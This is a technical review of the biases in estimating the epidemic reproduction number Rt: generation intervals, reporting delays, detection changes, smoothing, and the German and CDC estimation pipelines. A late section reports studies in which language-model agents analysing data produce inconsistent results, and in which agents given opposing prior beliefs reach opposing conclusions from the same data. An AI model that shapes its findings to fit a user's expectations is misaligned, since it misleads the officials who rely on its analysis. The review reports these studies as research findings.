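| 15 days (6) | 2.6 | 62% | 0.32 |

An interval that is too long therefore pushes R away from 1, upwards in a growing epidemic and downwards in a shrinking one, while an interval that is too short pulls R towards 1. Gostic and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave the Cori method wrong intervals in simulations. When cases are steady, every interval gives an R of 1, so a wrong interval mainly distorts how much transmission a government thinks it must prevent, as with EpiNow2's one-day default. The distortion is likely to be worst early on, when R is high and few people have studied the interval.

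Wallinga and Lipsitch also showed that, for a given growth rate and mean interval, R is highest if all intervals are equal. With a mean of 12 days, that maximum is 2.3, while an exponential distribution gives 1.8. Gostic and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which R began at 2 and the intervals varied less than in an exponential distribution. An estimator that assumes an exponential distribution gave values that were too low. The formula for that distribution suggests an estimate of about 1.83.

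Intervals measured during an outbreak tend to be too short. Contact tracers in a growing epidemic find the quick transmissions first, because the slow ones have not happened yet. Kenah, Lipsitch and Robins (2007), in *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis*, describe another cause. When several infectious people could infect the same person, the one who transmits first does, so the average interval shrinks as infection becomes common. Isolating patients also shortens the interval by preventing late transmissions, so a value measured before an isolation policy may be too long once the policy takes effect. Entering a range of intervals does not correct these errors because, as Gostic and colleagues point out, a range centred on the wrong value widens the credible interval around an estimate that is still wrong.

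Estimates of Rt from real data also depend on assumptions. *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data* (2025) fitted three methods to data from REACT-1, a survey that tested random samples of people in England for COVID-19. The methods gave very similar estimates of infection levels and growth rates, but their Rt estimates differed more.

### Delays and missing recent cases

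Without a correction for the delay between infection and report, the estimated Rt curve lags the true one by roughly the average delay. The estimate is therefore too high when transmission is falling, as after a lockdown begins, and too low when it is rising, as after a reopening.

Gostic and colleagues compared three corrections for reporting delays on simulated cases and deaths. The least accurate subtracts a randomly drawn delay from each report date. Real delays already spread one day's infections over many report dates, and subtracting random delays spreads them further, which flattens peaks and hides sudden changes. Moving the whole curve back by the average delay worked better. Deconvolution, which calculates the series of infections most likely to have produced the reports, worked best, but it needs an accurate delay distribution. Errors were larger for deaths than for cases because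 the time from infection to death varies more.

Missing recent cases bias the latest estimate downwards. Suppose surveillance eventually records a steady 200 cases a day, and every generation interval is exactly five days. If the counts for the last three days are so far 90%, 70% and 40% complete, the latest week shows 1,200 cases instead of 1,400. The cases that infected them occurred five days earlier and are fully counted, so the estimate of Rt is 1,200/1,400, or 0.86, although the epidemic is not shrinking. Nowcasting corrects for the missing cases as long as past reporting delays still apply. If a laboratory backlog makes reports slower than before, the correction is too small and the estimate remains too low. Gostic and colleagues mention a simpler remedy, which is to drop the last few dates or mark them as unreliable.

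### Changes in the share of infections detected

Suppose 1,000 people are infected in one round and 950 in the next, so Rt is 0.95. If surveillance detects 20% of infections throughout, it records 200 cases and then 190, and the ratio is still 0.95. Constant under-reporting therefore cancels out of the ratio, but only approximately in practice, because fewer recorded cases mean more noise. The credible intervals of standard methods also leave out the uncertainty from undetected infections.

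If the share of infections detected changes between generations, the estimate becomes the true Rt multiplied by the new share and divided by the old one. For example, if 1,000 infections lead to 950 in the next generation, the true Rt is 0.95. If the detected share rises from 20% to 22% over the same period, detected cases rise from 200 to 209. The estimate is then 209/200, or 1.045, so an epidemic that is shrinking by 5% per generation appears to be growing by 4.5%.

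After a single rise in the detected share of infections, the error disappears once the new share has applied long enough to affect both sums equally. If testing expands for months, the estimate can stay too high for that long. If laboratories reach their capacity during a surge, the detected share falls and the estimate can be too low to show real growth.

England's experience in 2020 suggests how much the choice of data source can change an estimate. In *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number*, Sherratt, Abbott and colleagues (2021) ran EpiNow2 separately on positive tests, hospital admissions and deaths. In the North East and Yorkshire, Rt first fell below 1 on 1 April according to admissions and on 22 April according to positive tests. The national estimates were close from mid-April to the end of May, but then for 78 days the estimate from positive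 tests averaged 14% higher than the one from deaths.

Mass community testing began on 3 May, which would raise the estimate from positive tests. People under 50 went from 24% of positive tests in late March to 77% in late August. Younger people rarely die of COVID-19, so the share of infections that ended in death fell as infections moved to them. This probably made the estimate from deaths too low. A 14% gap between the two estimates, sustained for 78 days, implies that the ratio of cases to deaths rose more than tenfold. Sherratt and colleagues could not establish how much of this came from testing and how much from age, and they recommend publishing the separate estimates side by side instead of pooling them.

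*Estimates of regional infectivity of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* also applied one method to several data sources, and found no systematic bias after the first peak. This may be compatible with the results of Sherratt and colleagues, because the paper mostly discusses the spring lockdown, and their national estimates also agreed with one another for much of that period.

### Weekend reporting

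A late report can bias an estimate even if it arrives within the same week. In *Robust estimation of the time-dependent reproduction number*, Ogi-Gittins, Steyn and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 influenza outbreaks with a true Rt of 1.5 for seven weeks and 0.75 for the next five. They then moved some Saturday and Sunday cases to the following Monday, using 101 probabilities of prompt weekend reporting from 0% to 100%, which produced 101,000 datasets.

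When used to produce one estimate per week, the Cori method tended to overestimate Rt during growth and underestimate it during decline. In one example, clinics reported half of weekend cases on time, and only 5 of the method's 11 weekly credible intervals contained the true Rt. Adding up cases from Wednesday to Tuesday put each late report in the right week, and a method designed for weekly totals then produced 11 intervals that all contained the true value. Without a weekend effect, the weekly method was only slightly less accurate than the Cori method.

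The direction of the bias follows from the renewal equation. Moving a case from Saturday to Monday doesn't change the week's total, but it moves some of that case's infectiousness into the next week. In a growing epidemic, each week loses more infectiousness this way than it gains from the smaller week before. The method divides by the sum of this infectiousness, which is now too small, so Rt comes out too high. In a declining epidemic, Rt comes out too low.

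Such errors can matter for planning. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues calculate that ten cases lead to a total of 208 after five generations if Rt is 1.5, and to 331 if it is 1.7. However, they used a serial interval of only 2.6 days, and a preliminary test suggested that the bias may be smaller for diseases with longer intervals. They also applied the Cori method without a weekday correction, whereas EpiNow2 includes one.

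### The smoothing window

A trailing window mixes old transmission with new. Suppose Rt drops overnight from 1.2 to 0.8 and the software uses a seven-day window. After three days, the window contains four days at 1.2 and three at 0.8, so the estimate is 1.03 if infectiousness is about equal on each day. It falls below 1 on the fourth day. Estimates are too high after a fall in transmission and too low after a rise. Gostic and colleagues recommend assigning each estimate to the middle of its window instead of the end. This corrects the timing but leaves no estimate for the last few days.

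A stronger assumption about how Rt changes can lead modellers to report a decline sooner. During Auckland's 2021 outbreak, New Zealand's official modellers assumed that Rt had one fixed value before the lockdown of 18 August and another afterwards. Officials first reported an R below 1 on 29 August, two days before any of Steyn and Parag's four fitted models signalled a possible decline. Treating the whole lockdown as one period meant that each estimate used more data, but if Rt was changing during that period, the official uncertainty range was too narrow.

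### Imported cases, small counts and mixed populations

Counting people infected elsewhere as local infections inflates Rt. Suppose a week has 100 cases, total infectiousness is 95, and 30 of the patients caught the disease abroad. Treating every case as local gives an estimate of 100/95, or 1.05. The correct estimate is 70/95, or 0.74, because the travellers are not new local infections, though they still count as possible sources of later ones. The common estimators can make this correction if given travel histories. The Cori method also often overestimates Rt at the start of a data series, because infections from before surveillance began are missing from the total infectiousness.

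Small counts mostly add noise. *Time-varying reproduction number estimation* (2025) simulated epidemics in a population of 100,000. When R0 was about 1.15 and daily cases were few, the estimates fluctuated around the true value. A prior with a high mean adds an upward bias, as in the ten-case example with EpiEstim. Small counts also increase delay, because modellers lengthen the window in response to the noise.

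An average over groups can hide growth in one of them. Suppose 900 people are infected in a region where R is 0.8, and 100 in a town where R is 1.5, with no transmission between the two. The combined R is 0.87. Total infections fall from 1,000 to 870, 801 and 798 over three rounds of transmission, then rise to 875 and 1,054. The combined R stays below 1 for those first three rounds, while infections in the town more than triple. *Collaborative outbreak modelling for decision support* (Sherratt, 2024) concludes that combining several models' estimates may also obscure an outbreak if the estimates describe different groups.

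*How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy?* argues that R is estimated from people who have already been infected, who tend to belong to the groups most prone to infection, so projections that apply it to everyone else will be too high. The paper does not measure this effect, which matters more for long projections than for estimates of current transmission. Mixed populations also complicate the formula that derives Rt from the growth rate. According to *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* (2025), the relationship then depends on who has contact with whom and on each group's own generation intervals, so a single mean and standard deviation for the generation interval may not be enough.

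### Narrow intervals and correct intervals

A credible interval narrows as cases increase, even if the estimate is wrong. In the ascertainment example, the true Rt was 0.95, but a 10% rise in detection brought reported cases to 209, against an infectiousness of 200. The next table applies the Cori formula to the same epidemic at three sizes, with EpiEstim's default prior.

| Cases in window | Total infectiousness | Mean Rt | 95% credible interval | Calculated probability of growth | Interval contains 0.95? |
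|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 209 | 200 | 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.20 | 75% | Yes |
| 2,090 | 2,000 | 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.09 | 98% | No |
| 20,900 | 20,000 | 1.05 | 1.03 to 1.06 | Over 99.9% | No |

The bias is about 0.1 in every row. With 209 cases, noise makes the interval wide enough to include the true value, but with 20,900 the interval is so narrow that a government would be nearly certain that a shrinking epidemic was growing.

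Statisticians check intervals by their coverage, the share that contain the true value, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Steyn and Parag measured coverage on three simulated epidemics, one where Rt drifted at random, one where it rose and fell in waves, and one where it jumped. EpiEstim's default 95% intervals contained the true Rt only 8.9% of the time in the wave-like epidemic and 74.4% of the time in the one with jumps. When they estimated the amount of smoothing from the data, coverage rose to 81.1% and 94.4%, respectively. EpiFilter, another program, lets Rt drift slightly each day instead of using a window. Estimating the amount of smoothing from the data raised its coverage in the wave-like epidemic from 81.1% to 92.2%.

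These percentages come from a single simulated epidemic of each kind and depend on how fast the true Rt changes. In further simulations, faster changes made the default settings perform worse. Larger case counts also made EpiEstim perform worse, even with the improved smoothing. EpiEstim assumes that Rt is constant throughout each window, but the windows overlap, so this cannot be true of every window unless Rt never changes. With more cases, EpiEstim's uncertainty intervals narrow around an average that no longer matches the current Rt.

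Intervals can be too narrow even if Rt is constant. The Cori method's Poisson assumption makes the variance of daily cases equal to their mean. Real counts usually vary more, which is called overdispersion, because a few people infect many others and because reporting is irregular. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number* (Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method's standard error does not reflect how erratic the counts are. If the variance is φ times the mean, the true standard error is larger by a factor of √φ.

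One study simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of four combinations of R and overdispersion, with R constant and the serial interval correct. For an R of 1.5 and a variance 1.5 times the mean, the Poisson method's 90% intervals contained the true value 82% of the time. This fell to 50% when the variance was six times the mean. For three methods that estimate the extra variation, the intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time.

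Němcová and colleagues then reanalysed outbreaks of influenza in the US military, COVID-19 in Austria and Ebola in Guinea. For influenza and COVID-19, the Poisson intervals were too narrow to distinguish from the central line on a graph. For Ebola, the Poisson intervals rarely included 1, which implied confidence in most periods about whether the outbreak was growing or shrinking, but the corrected intervals often did. The corrected intervals may be too wide in places, because the methods treat regular weekday patterns as random variation. They also do not correct for bias. In the table above, for example, a variance six times the mean would widen the last row's interval to about 1.01 to 1.08, which still excludes 0.95.

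### What software can detect

Software can detect an error that leaves a recognisable pattern in the data. When Němcová and colleagues ran a standard test for overdispersion, it rejected the Poisson assumption in every time window for influenza and COVID-19 and in more than three-quarters of the windows for Ebola. A program can also choose how much to smooth by checking which setting best predicted the next day's count.

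Other errors leave no such pattern. Counts of 200 followed by 209 fit a true Rt of 1.045 with steady testing and a true Rt of 0.95 with a 10% rise in detection equally well, so no test on those counts alone can separate the two explanations. Similarly, a ten-day doubling time fits all three generation intervals in the first table. Gostic and colleagues say that software can sometimes estimate the serial interval together with Rt if the data are good enough, but they advise caution because this gives the observed interval, not the one the renewal equation needs.

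| Source of error | What software can check | What people need to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Generation interval | Little, since many intervals fit the same counts | Studies of infected pairs, and news of isolation policies |
| Missing recent cases | How much earlier counts grew after publication, if it keeps old versions | News of a backlog or a new reporting system |
| Changing ascertainment | Whether cases, admissions and deaths disagree | Testing rules, and who is coming forward |
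| Weekend reporting | A seven-day cycle | Public holidays, and when late reports arrive |
| Smoothing window | How well each setting predicts new counts | Dates of measures that could change Rt suddenly |
| Imported cases | Nothing, unless the records include travel | Travel histories |
| Small counts | The number of cases in the window | Whether the cases come from one event |
| Mixed populations | Different trends by age or place, if the records include them | Which groups mix, and where outbreaks have begun |
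| Overdispersion | Whether counts vary more than the model allows | Whether the cause is superspreading or batch reporting |

If a health ministry starts offering tests to people without symptoms, an automated pipeline that receives only daily case counts will treat the extra cases as extra transmission. Someone who knows about the change can mark the estimates for the following weeks as potentially biased, as Gostic and colleagues suggest.

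Correcting the estimates requires a measure of infection that does not depend on who seeks a test. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* combined ordinary test counts with results from the randomised REACT survey. The researchers used the survey to estimate how much more likely infected people were to get tested than uninfected people, and adjusted estimates of local infection levels and Rt accordingly. They validated the method against seven months of held-back survey data. Estimating R and the growth rate became difficult when the UK scaled down its routine surveillance. To continue producing estimates, McCabe, Danelian and colleagues (2024) used the Office for National Statistics' infection survey in *Inferring community transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in the United Kingdom*.

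## Comparisons of estimates made for the same epidemic

In 2020 Markus Söder, the premier of Bavaria, cited an R of 0.57 for his state, and opposition politicians responded by demanding looser restrictions. On the same day, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal public health agency, put Bavaria's R at 0.9. The state health office later explained that Söder's figure came from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, and that the Bavarian authorities followed both institutes' estimates without always saying which they were quoting.

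Infections fall by 43% in each round of transmission when R is 0.57, and by 10% when R is 0.9. Part of the gap between the estimates probably came from the generation interval. In 2021 RKI assumed that every interval lasted four days, while HZI's model implied a mean of 10.3 days. A decline that gives an R of 0.9 with RKI's interval gives about 0.75 with HZI's. If the two groups already used these intervals in 2020, the choice of interval accounts for nearly half of the gap.

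### Eight estimates for Germany

*Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram et al., 2023) recounts the Bavarian episode and compares the estimates that eight teams published for Germany as a whole. Brockhaus and colleagues, who include members of seven of the teams, reran most of the models with altered settings. All eight systems were automated pipelines, which typically updated their estimates every day.

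| Team | Model | Smoothing of Rt | Mean generation interval (standard deviation), days | Source of case counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RKI | Cori method | 7-day window | 4.0 (0) | RKI, by symptom onset |
| ETH Zurich | Cori method | 3-day window | 4.8 (2.3) | RKI, by symptom onset |
| Swiss Data Science Center (SDSC) | Cori method | 4-day window | 4.8 (2.3) | Johns Hopkins University |
| Technical University of Ilmenau | Cori method | 1-day window | 5.6 (4.2) | RKI, by test date |
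| epiforecasts | EpiNow2 | Gradual daily change | 3.6 (3.1) | World Health Organization |
| rtlive, at the Jülich research centre | Bayesian model with test volumes | Gradual daily change | 4.7 (2.9) | RKI, by test date |
| globalrt, an international dashboard | Growth rate converted to R | Gradual daily change | 7 (7) | Johns Hopkins University |
| HZI | Simulated stages of infection | 10-day window, then a 7-day average | 10.3 (7.6) | RKI, by test date, and deaths |

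The comparison covers April 2020 to early June 2021, using estimates that the teams published on 10 or 11 July 2021. The data for that period had settled by then, so missing recent cases cannot explain the differences. In the first half of 2021, the teams' estimates still often fell on opposite sides of 1, though Brockhaus and colleagues don't count how many days this happened. On average, two teams' estimates for the same day differed by 0.15, which is large given that most estimates lay between 0.75 and 1.25.

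The teams also reported very different levels of uncertainty. SDSC and Ilmenau published very narrow 95% intervals, and some pairs of teams had intervals that hardly overlapped. The intervals for rtlive's and globalrt's real-time estimates were so wide that they almost always included 1. A minister would usually have had a definite answer about whether the epidemic was growing from SDSC's estimates, but almost never from globalrt's.

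### Aligning the choices

To find the causes, Brockhaus and colleagues gave all the teams the same case data, then the same seven-day window where a model used one, then the same generation interval, and finally shifted the curves in time to line them up. Their preprint lists the difference between every pair of teams at each step. The averages below come from those lists, except the published figure of 0.15.

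| Choices aligned so far | Average difference, all eight teams | Average difference without Ilmenau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Case data | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Case data and window | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Case data, window and generation interval | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All of these, and timing | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Using the same case data did not bring the teams' estimates closer together. Aligning the window brought them much closer, but almost entirely because it changed the estimates from Ilmenau, whose one-day window had made them swing with the weekly reporting cycle. Among the other seven teams, most of the disagreement came from differences in the generation interval and timing.

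The result of each step depends on the order of the steps, so Brockhaus and colleagues ran a second test. They started from a plain Cori estimate with a seven-day window and a mean interval of four days, and changed one choice at a time.

| Choice varied | Options tried | Average difference between two options |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 1, 3, 4 or 7 days | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Generation interval | Means from 3.6 to 10.3 days | 0.01 to 0.17 |
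| Case data | Four series | 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Preparing the data | None, or one of three teams' procedures | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Estimation method | Seven teams' models | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The differences attributed to window length are larger than its effect on the published estimates, because ETH and SDSC smoothed out the weekly cycle before applying their short windows. Among the generation intervals, HZI's long one had the largest effects. Intervals with means between 3.6 and 5.6 days gave estimates that differed by at most 0.06, which is about the same as the difference between methods.

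With everything aligned, estimates from the two closest teams differed by 0.01 on average, and those from the two furthest apart by 0.07. These differences are small enough for most purposes, but two teams' estimates could still fall on opposite sides of 1 when transmission is nearly steady. The four versions of the Cori method also still gave narrower uncertainty intervals than epiforecasts, rtlive and globalrt. When Brockhaus and colleagues replaced the Poisson assumption in the Cori method with one that allows for overdispersion, its intervals became about as wide as globalrt's.

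The timing differences matter most to anyone judging whether a measure worked. The teams assumed different delays between infection and report, and rtlive and globalrt estimated the case reproduction number, which changes about one generation interval earlier than the instantaneous one. Brockhaus and colleagues had to shift rtlive's curve by 15 days relative to RKI's to make the two match. These two teams could therefore date the same fall in Rt in spring 2021 about two weeks apart, and a restriction introduced between those dates would seem to have caused the fall by one team's estimates but to have come after it by the other's.

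Experts who use the software directly also have trouble dating its estimates. *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* (Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 workshop where researchers and public health staff tried out the available packages. Results from different packages sometimes lagged one another, and participants found the lags hard to explain from the documentation. For some packages, they couldn't tell whether an estimate applied to the middle or the end of its smoothing window.

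### Revisions as data came in

The eight teams also changed their own estimates for past dates. Brockhaus and colleagues compared each estimate published between October 2020 and July 2021 with the one the same team published 70 days later for the same date. A reliable 95% interval should contain the later estimate nearly every time.

The globalrt intervals always contained the later estimate, and the rtlive intervals did about 95% of the time. ETH's intervals did between 40% and 75% of the time, and more often after January 2021, when the team widened them to include more sources of uncertainty. SDSC published EpiEstim's default intervals, which contained the later estimate only about 25% of the time. The share of Ilmenau's intervals that contained the later estimate fell to zero for estimates eight days old, which the team later revised by 0.31 on average.

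More than a third of the Ilmenau and rtlive estimates for recent dates later moved to the other side of 1, changing whether the epidemic appeared to be growing or shrinking. About half of these were small changes close to 1. The rest went from below 0.97 to above 1.03 or the reverse. The original rtlive intervals usually included values on both sides of 1, so a reader who looked at them would not have been misled.

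Late reports caused many of the revisions. Ilmenau did not correct for them, so its recent estimates started too low and later rose. RKI corrected for them slightly too little, and German journalists noticed in autumn 2020 that its estimates tended to rise after publication. The epiforecasts, rtlive and globalrt estimates were revised for another reason. Their models assume that Rt changes gradually, so for the latest days they mostly extended its recent path. As a result, the teams tended to revise their estimates upwards when Rt was rising and downwards when it was falling.

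HZI's estimates barely changed when late reports arrived, because they effectively averaged over 16 days and the reports affected only the last few. But they were further from the other teams' estimates than any except Ilmenau's. An absence of revisions therefore doesn't show that a team's early estimates were right, although frequent large revisions do show that they were unreliable. High coverage can also be uninformative, as globalrt achieved it with intervals too wide to distinguish growth from decline.

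### Early estimates of R0 for COVID-19

Estimates varied much more at the start of the pandemic, when researchers had far less to work with than the German teams, who had more than a year of data from one country. *Reliability of Early Estimates of the Basic Reproduction Number of COVID-19* (Dhungel, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) found 151 studies published by September 2020 that estimated R0 before control measures, and pooled the 81 that reported an uncertainty range. Their estimates ran from 0.4 to 12.58, with an average of 2.66 (95% confidence interval 2.41 to 2.94).

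That interval is for the average, and estimates from individual studies varied far more. Given the variation between studies that Dhungel and colleagues measured, the R0 in another such study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 7.9.

Location explained some of the variation in the estimates. The average was 3.40 for Wuhan but 1.50 for China outside Hubei province, and 4.09 for the United States but 1.91 for India. Estimates also differed by method, averaging 3.06 for exponential growth models and 2.24 for a mixed group of less common methods. Studies whose data ended in January 2020 averaged 3.34, compared with 2.18 for those whose data ended in March. The length of the data series made little difference. Estimates still varied widely within each of these groups, including among studies with more than two months of data.

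The serial interval was another likely cause. Dhungel and colleagues cite a study that found it shrank from 7.8 to 2.6 days between January and February 2020. If cases double every five days and all intervals are equal, the longer value gives an R of 2.9 and the shorter one 1.4. Dhungel and colleagues argue that the serial interval can't be the whole explanation, because models that simulate stages of infection don't require one and their results also varied widely. However, such models need assumptions about how long people are infectious, and those assumptions imply a generation interval, as in HZI's case, which weakens the argument.

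The next table shows what different values would have meant for policy. Its last column applies the 75% cut in transmission that Birrell and colleagues attributed to England's first lockdown.

| R0 | Where the value comes from | Share of transmission to prevent | R after a 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Lowest pooled study | None | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | Average for China outside Hubei | 33% | 0.4 |
| 2.66 | Overall average | 62% | 0.7 |
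| 4.09 | Average for the United States | 76% | 1.0 |
| 12.58 | Highest pooled study | 92% | 3.1 |

If the lowest estimate of R0 were correct, the outbreak would have ended without any intervention. If the highest were correct, each infected person would still have infected three others under a strict national lockdown, and governments would have needed much harsher measures or a vaccine that protected nearly everyone. Dhungel and colleagues say that this range made it "very easy for governments to pick values consistent with their political priorities". As an example, they cite the British government's chief scientific adviser, who said in March 2020 that herd immunity would require about 60% of people to be immune. That figure corresponds to an R0 of 2.5, and only 31% of the estimates published by then were 2.5 or lower. Dhungel and colleagues recommend that governments stop using R0 to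 set policy and rely on indicators such as hospital use, deaths and doubling times.

The estimates disagreed less than their full range suggests. About 68% of the 338 estimates in the review lay between 1.5 and 4, and only 6% were below 1. Some of the variation also reflected real differences in R0, which depends on how people live and mix and can be higher in a crowded city than in a rural province. But even 1.5 and 4 imply very different policies, because stopping growth requires preventing a third of transmission if R0 is 1.5 and three-quarters if it is 4.

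A more useful way to combine early estimates is to pool the growth rate and the generation interval separately. Brockhaus and colleagues credit this approach to *Reconciling early-outbreak estimates of the basic reproductive number and its uncertainty* (Park, Bolker and colleagues, 2020). Advisers can then see whether two groups disagree about how fast cases are rising, which more case data can settle, or about the generation interval, which requires studies of infected pairs.

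### Why no comparison can pick the right estimate

Researchers could observe Rt only by tracing every infection to its source, which is unrealistic in almost any epidemic. Later data improve the case counts but do not reveal the true Rt, so even the values calculated 70 days later in the German study were estimates. The results of tests on simulated epidemics depend on how researchers build the simulation, and accurate forecasts are only weak evidence of a correct Rt. Milando and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a standard measure for judging Rt estimates, and that comparisons on real data cannot identify the best method.

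Comparisons can still show that some estimates are wrong. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by 0.32, as those from Ilmenau and HZI did on average, at least one must be off by 0.16 or more. Agreement between estimates does not show that they are correct. ETH, SDSC and rtlive all took their generation interval from the same published study, so an error in that study would have affected all three. Their similar results are therefore weaker evidence than similar results from three independent measurements would be.

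*Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes combined estimates for England in September 2021. Models fitted to positive tests gave a combined range of 0.98 to 1.15, which suggested growth, while those fitted to hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93, which meant decline. Two versions of EpiNow2 from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, one fitted to cases and the other to admissions, also gave very different values.

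The modellers couldn't give more weight to the most accurate models, because they had no true values to score them against. They also decided against favouring models with narrow intervals, since these are not necessarily more accurate. They weighted all models equally and left it to a weekly meeting to exclude any with clear errors or implausible behaviour. Brockhaus and colleagues are wary of such averages because the models often use the same data, so their errors are related, and because an average of estimates that rest on different assumptions has no clear assumptions of its own.

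### Default settings and AI analysts

When software runs unattended, analytical choices such as the window and generation interval are left at defaults that nobody chose for the epidemic in question. SDSC's researchers, for example, had concentrated on improving the central estimates and left the uncertainty intervals as EpiEstim produced them. Those intervals excluded the later estimate about three-quarters of the time.

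A carefully chosen setting can also go out of date. Many COVID-19 estimates kept using intervals measured early in the pandemic, and ETH didn't adopt one for the Omicron variant until October 2022, almost a year after the variant appeared. An unattended pipeline would use the old interval until someone changed it.

Software can show how much the choice of window and generation interval matters by repeating an estimate with several values of each. The globalrt dashboard let users choose a mean generation interval between five and ten days. Brockhaus and colleagues call this promising, but suggest telling users which values the research supports. RKI, ETH, epiforecasts and rtlive all used means below five days, shorter than the dashboard's lowest setting.

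A language-model agent can make different analytic choices from one run to the next. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six language models to analyse Canadian government appointment records across 480 attempts. Runs with identical instructions and settings sometimes gave different estimates, even at the setting meant to make a model's output most predictable. Most of the differences arose in data preparation, where the instructions did not specify how to treat missing values or which records to include. Most runs found no statistically significant relationship, but the estimated effect varied in size and even direction.

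Other experiments suggest that the choice of model also matters. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed about as much as human teams had. Much of the disagreement was between model families, each of which favoured particular measures. A health department that ran one model many times could therefore underestimate the disagreement.

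Evidence is mixed on whether a user's expectations can steer the result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in four fields including public health. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), 20 runs on a question about immigration and social policy gave estimates broadly in line with those of human researchers. A prompt that described an anti-immigration researcher changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts.

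None of these four experiments estimated Rt, but an agent asked for Rt faces the same kinds of choices about missing data and methods. Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the whole spread of results. This would expose choices that vary between runs but not a mistake that every run shares, such as an outdated serial interval.

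## Automated estimation in routine use, and what expert review adds

An automated pipeline is harder to run for months than to run once. Hospitals stop reporting for a few days, laboratories clear backlogs, and governments change who can get a test, so software that worked last week can produce a wrong estimate this week. The organisations that ran such systems for years differed mainly in how much people checked the estimates before publication.

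### The EpiForecasts service

EpiForecasts, the London research group behind EpiNow2, began by estimating Rt for China in early 2020 and gradually extended the service to almost every country and to the regions of about ten of them. Every day its software downloaded public case counts, cleaned them and fitted a model to thousands of datasets. According to the group's methods paper, *Estimating the time-varying reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* (2020), each estimate used the latest 12 weeks of data. The group published the results on a website, where anyone could download them.

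The notes to EpiForecasts' code, *National and subnational estimates of the time-varying reproduction number for Covid-19*, list automatic checks that were mostly technical. Each batch of estimates had a time limit, and a log recorded whether the batch had failed or run out of time. The log could show that the software had finished, but not whether its estimates were plausible. Operators could also tell the program to skip regions with unstable results.

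In March 2022, a week before the service closed, the group's Sam Abbott and Sebastian Funk wrote that nobody had time to inspect the data and estimates every day, so the group "sometimes published nonsensical estimates" and then struggled to explain them to annoyed visitors. The model could correct for low weekend counts, but not for a sudden change in reporting or a huge spike on one day. If a region has a steady 100 cases a day and a laboratory adds 350 old results to today's count, a one-week window contains 1,050 cases instead of 700, and a simple estimate of Rt jumps from 1 to about 1.5. Anyone who knows about the backlog can move the old results to the right dates in a few minutes.

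The website had just over 500,000 users, and most of its page views were of estimates that the group was poorly placed to check. About 800,000 of the 1.2 million views were of the US estimates, compared with 20,000 for the explanation of the methods. The American regional estimates were among the most troublesome because each state reported cases in its own way and kept changing its practices. Abbott and Funk think their most useful work was probably in the UK, where they knew the data well and spoke often with policymakers.

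The World Health Organization and other bodies processed the estimates regularly, especially early on. EpiForecasts does not know whether this led to better decisions, or whether its estimates added much to what officials already had. Other researchers used the downloadable files in publications without contacting the group, and the group could not tell whether those researchers understood the limitations. When the group archived its UK results, *National and Subnational Estimates of the Covid 19 Reproduction Number* (Abbott, Bennett and colleagues, 2020) warned that the estimates would rise with more testing and fall with less. Someone who copies only the numbers into another model can easily miss such a warning.

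EpiForecasts tried to find people with local knowledge. It approached researchers about jointly managing the estimates for places they studied, and released its data-cleaning code so that others could add datasets. Releasing the code brought in several new datasets, but neither effort led to lasting collaborations.

The service ended on 31 March 2022 because a grant of computing time from Microsoft ran out. By then the team had worked beyond its capacity for two years, often out of hours, and had spent a surprising amount of time answering complaints and questions. Checking each of 2,000 datasets for one minute a day would have added 33 hours of work daily, a full day's work for more than four people.

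### The CDC pipeline

The US CDC used EpiNow2 from 2022 to 2026, but for only 52 areas: the whole country, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The data came from one national system, to which many hospitals automatically send records of emergency-department visits.

According to CDC's *cfa epinow2 pipeline*, the documentation for the code, the program read a settings file for each disease and area, then loaded the visit counts and the distributions that staff had already validated for the generation interval and delays. It ran the models in parallel on cloud computers and saved the estimates, technical diagnostics and a log for each run. A separate program handled plotting and scoring. Because the random seed was fixed, a reviewer who repeated a run with the same data and settings could expect the same result, whereas Cui and Alexander's language models sometimes gave different estimates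 under identical instructions.

People reviewed the incoming data every week and could withhold a state's estimate. CDC's *Rt*, a chapter of its modelling handbook, describes further checks on the results. Modellers compare each estimate with earlier ones for the same dates, and they confirm that Rt is above 1 when visits are clearly rising, after allowing for delays. These checks catch gross errors but would not catch a consistent bias, since an estimate can be stable from week to week and still be wrong, as the German comparison showed.

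CDC does not lead with a value for Rt. It publishes a category that depends on the probability that Rt is above 1:

| Probability that Rt is above 1 | Published category |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | Growing |
| 75% to 90% | Likely growing |
| 25% to 75% | Not changing |
| 10% to 25% | Likely declining |
| Below 10% | Declining |

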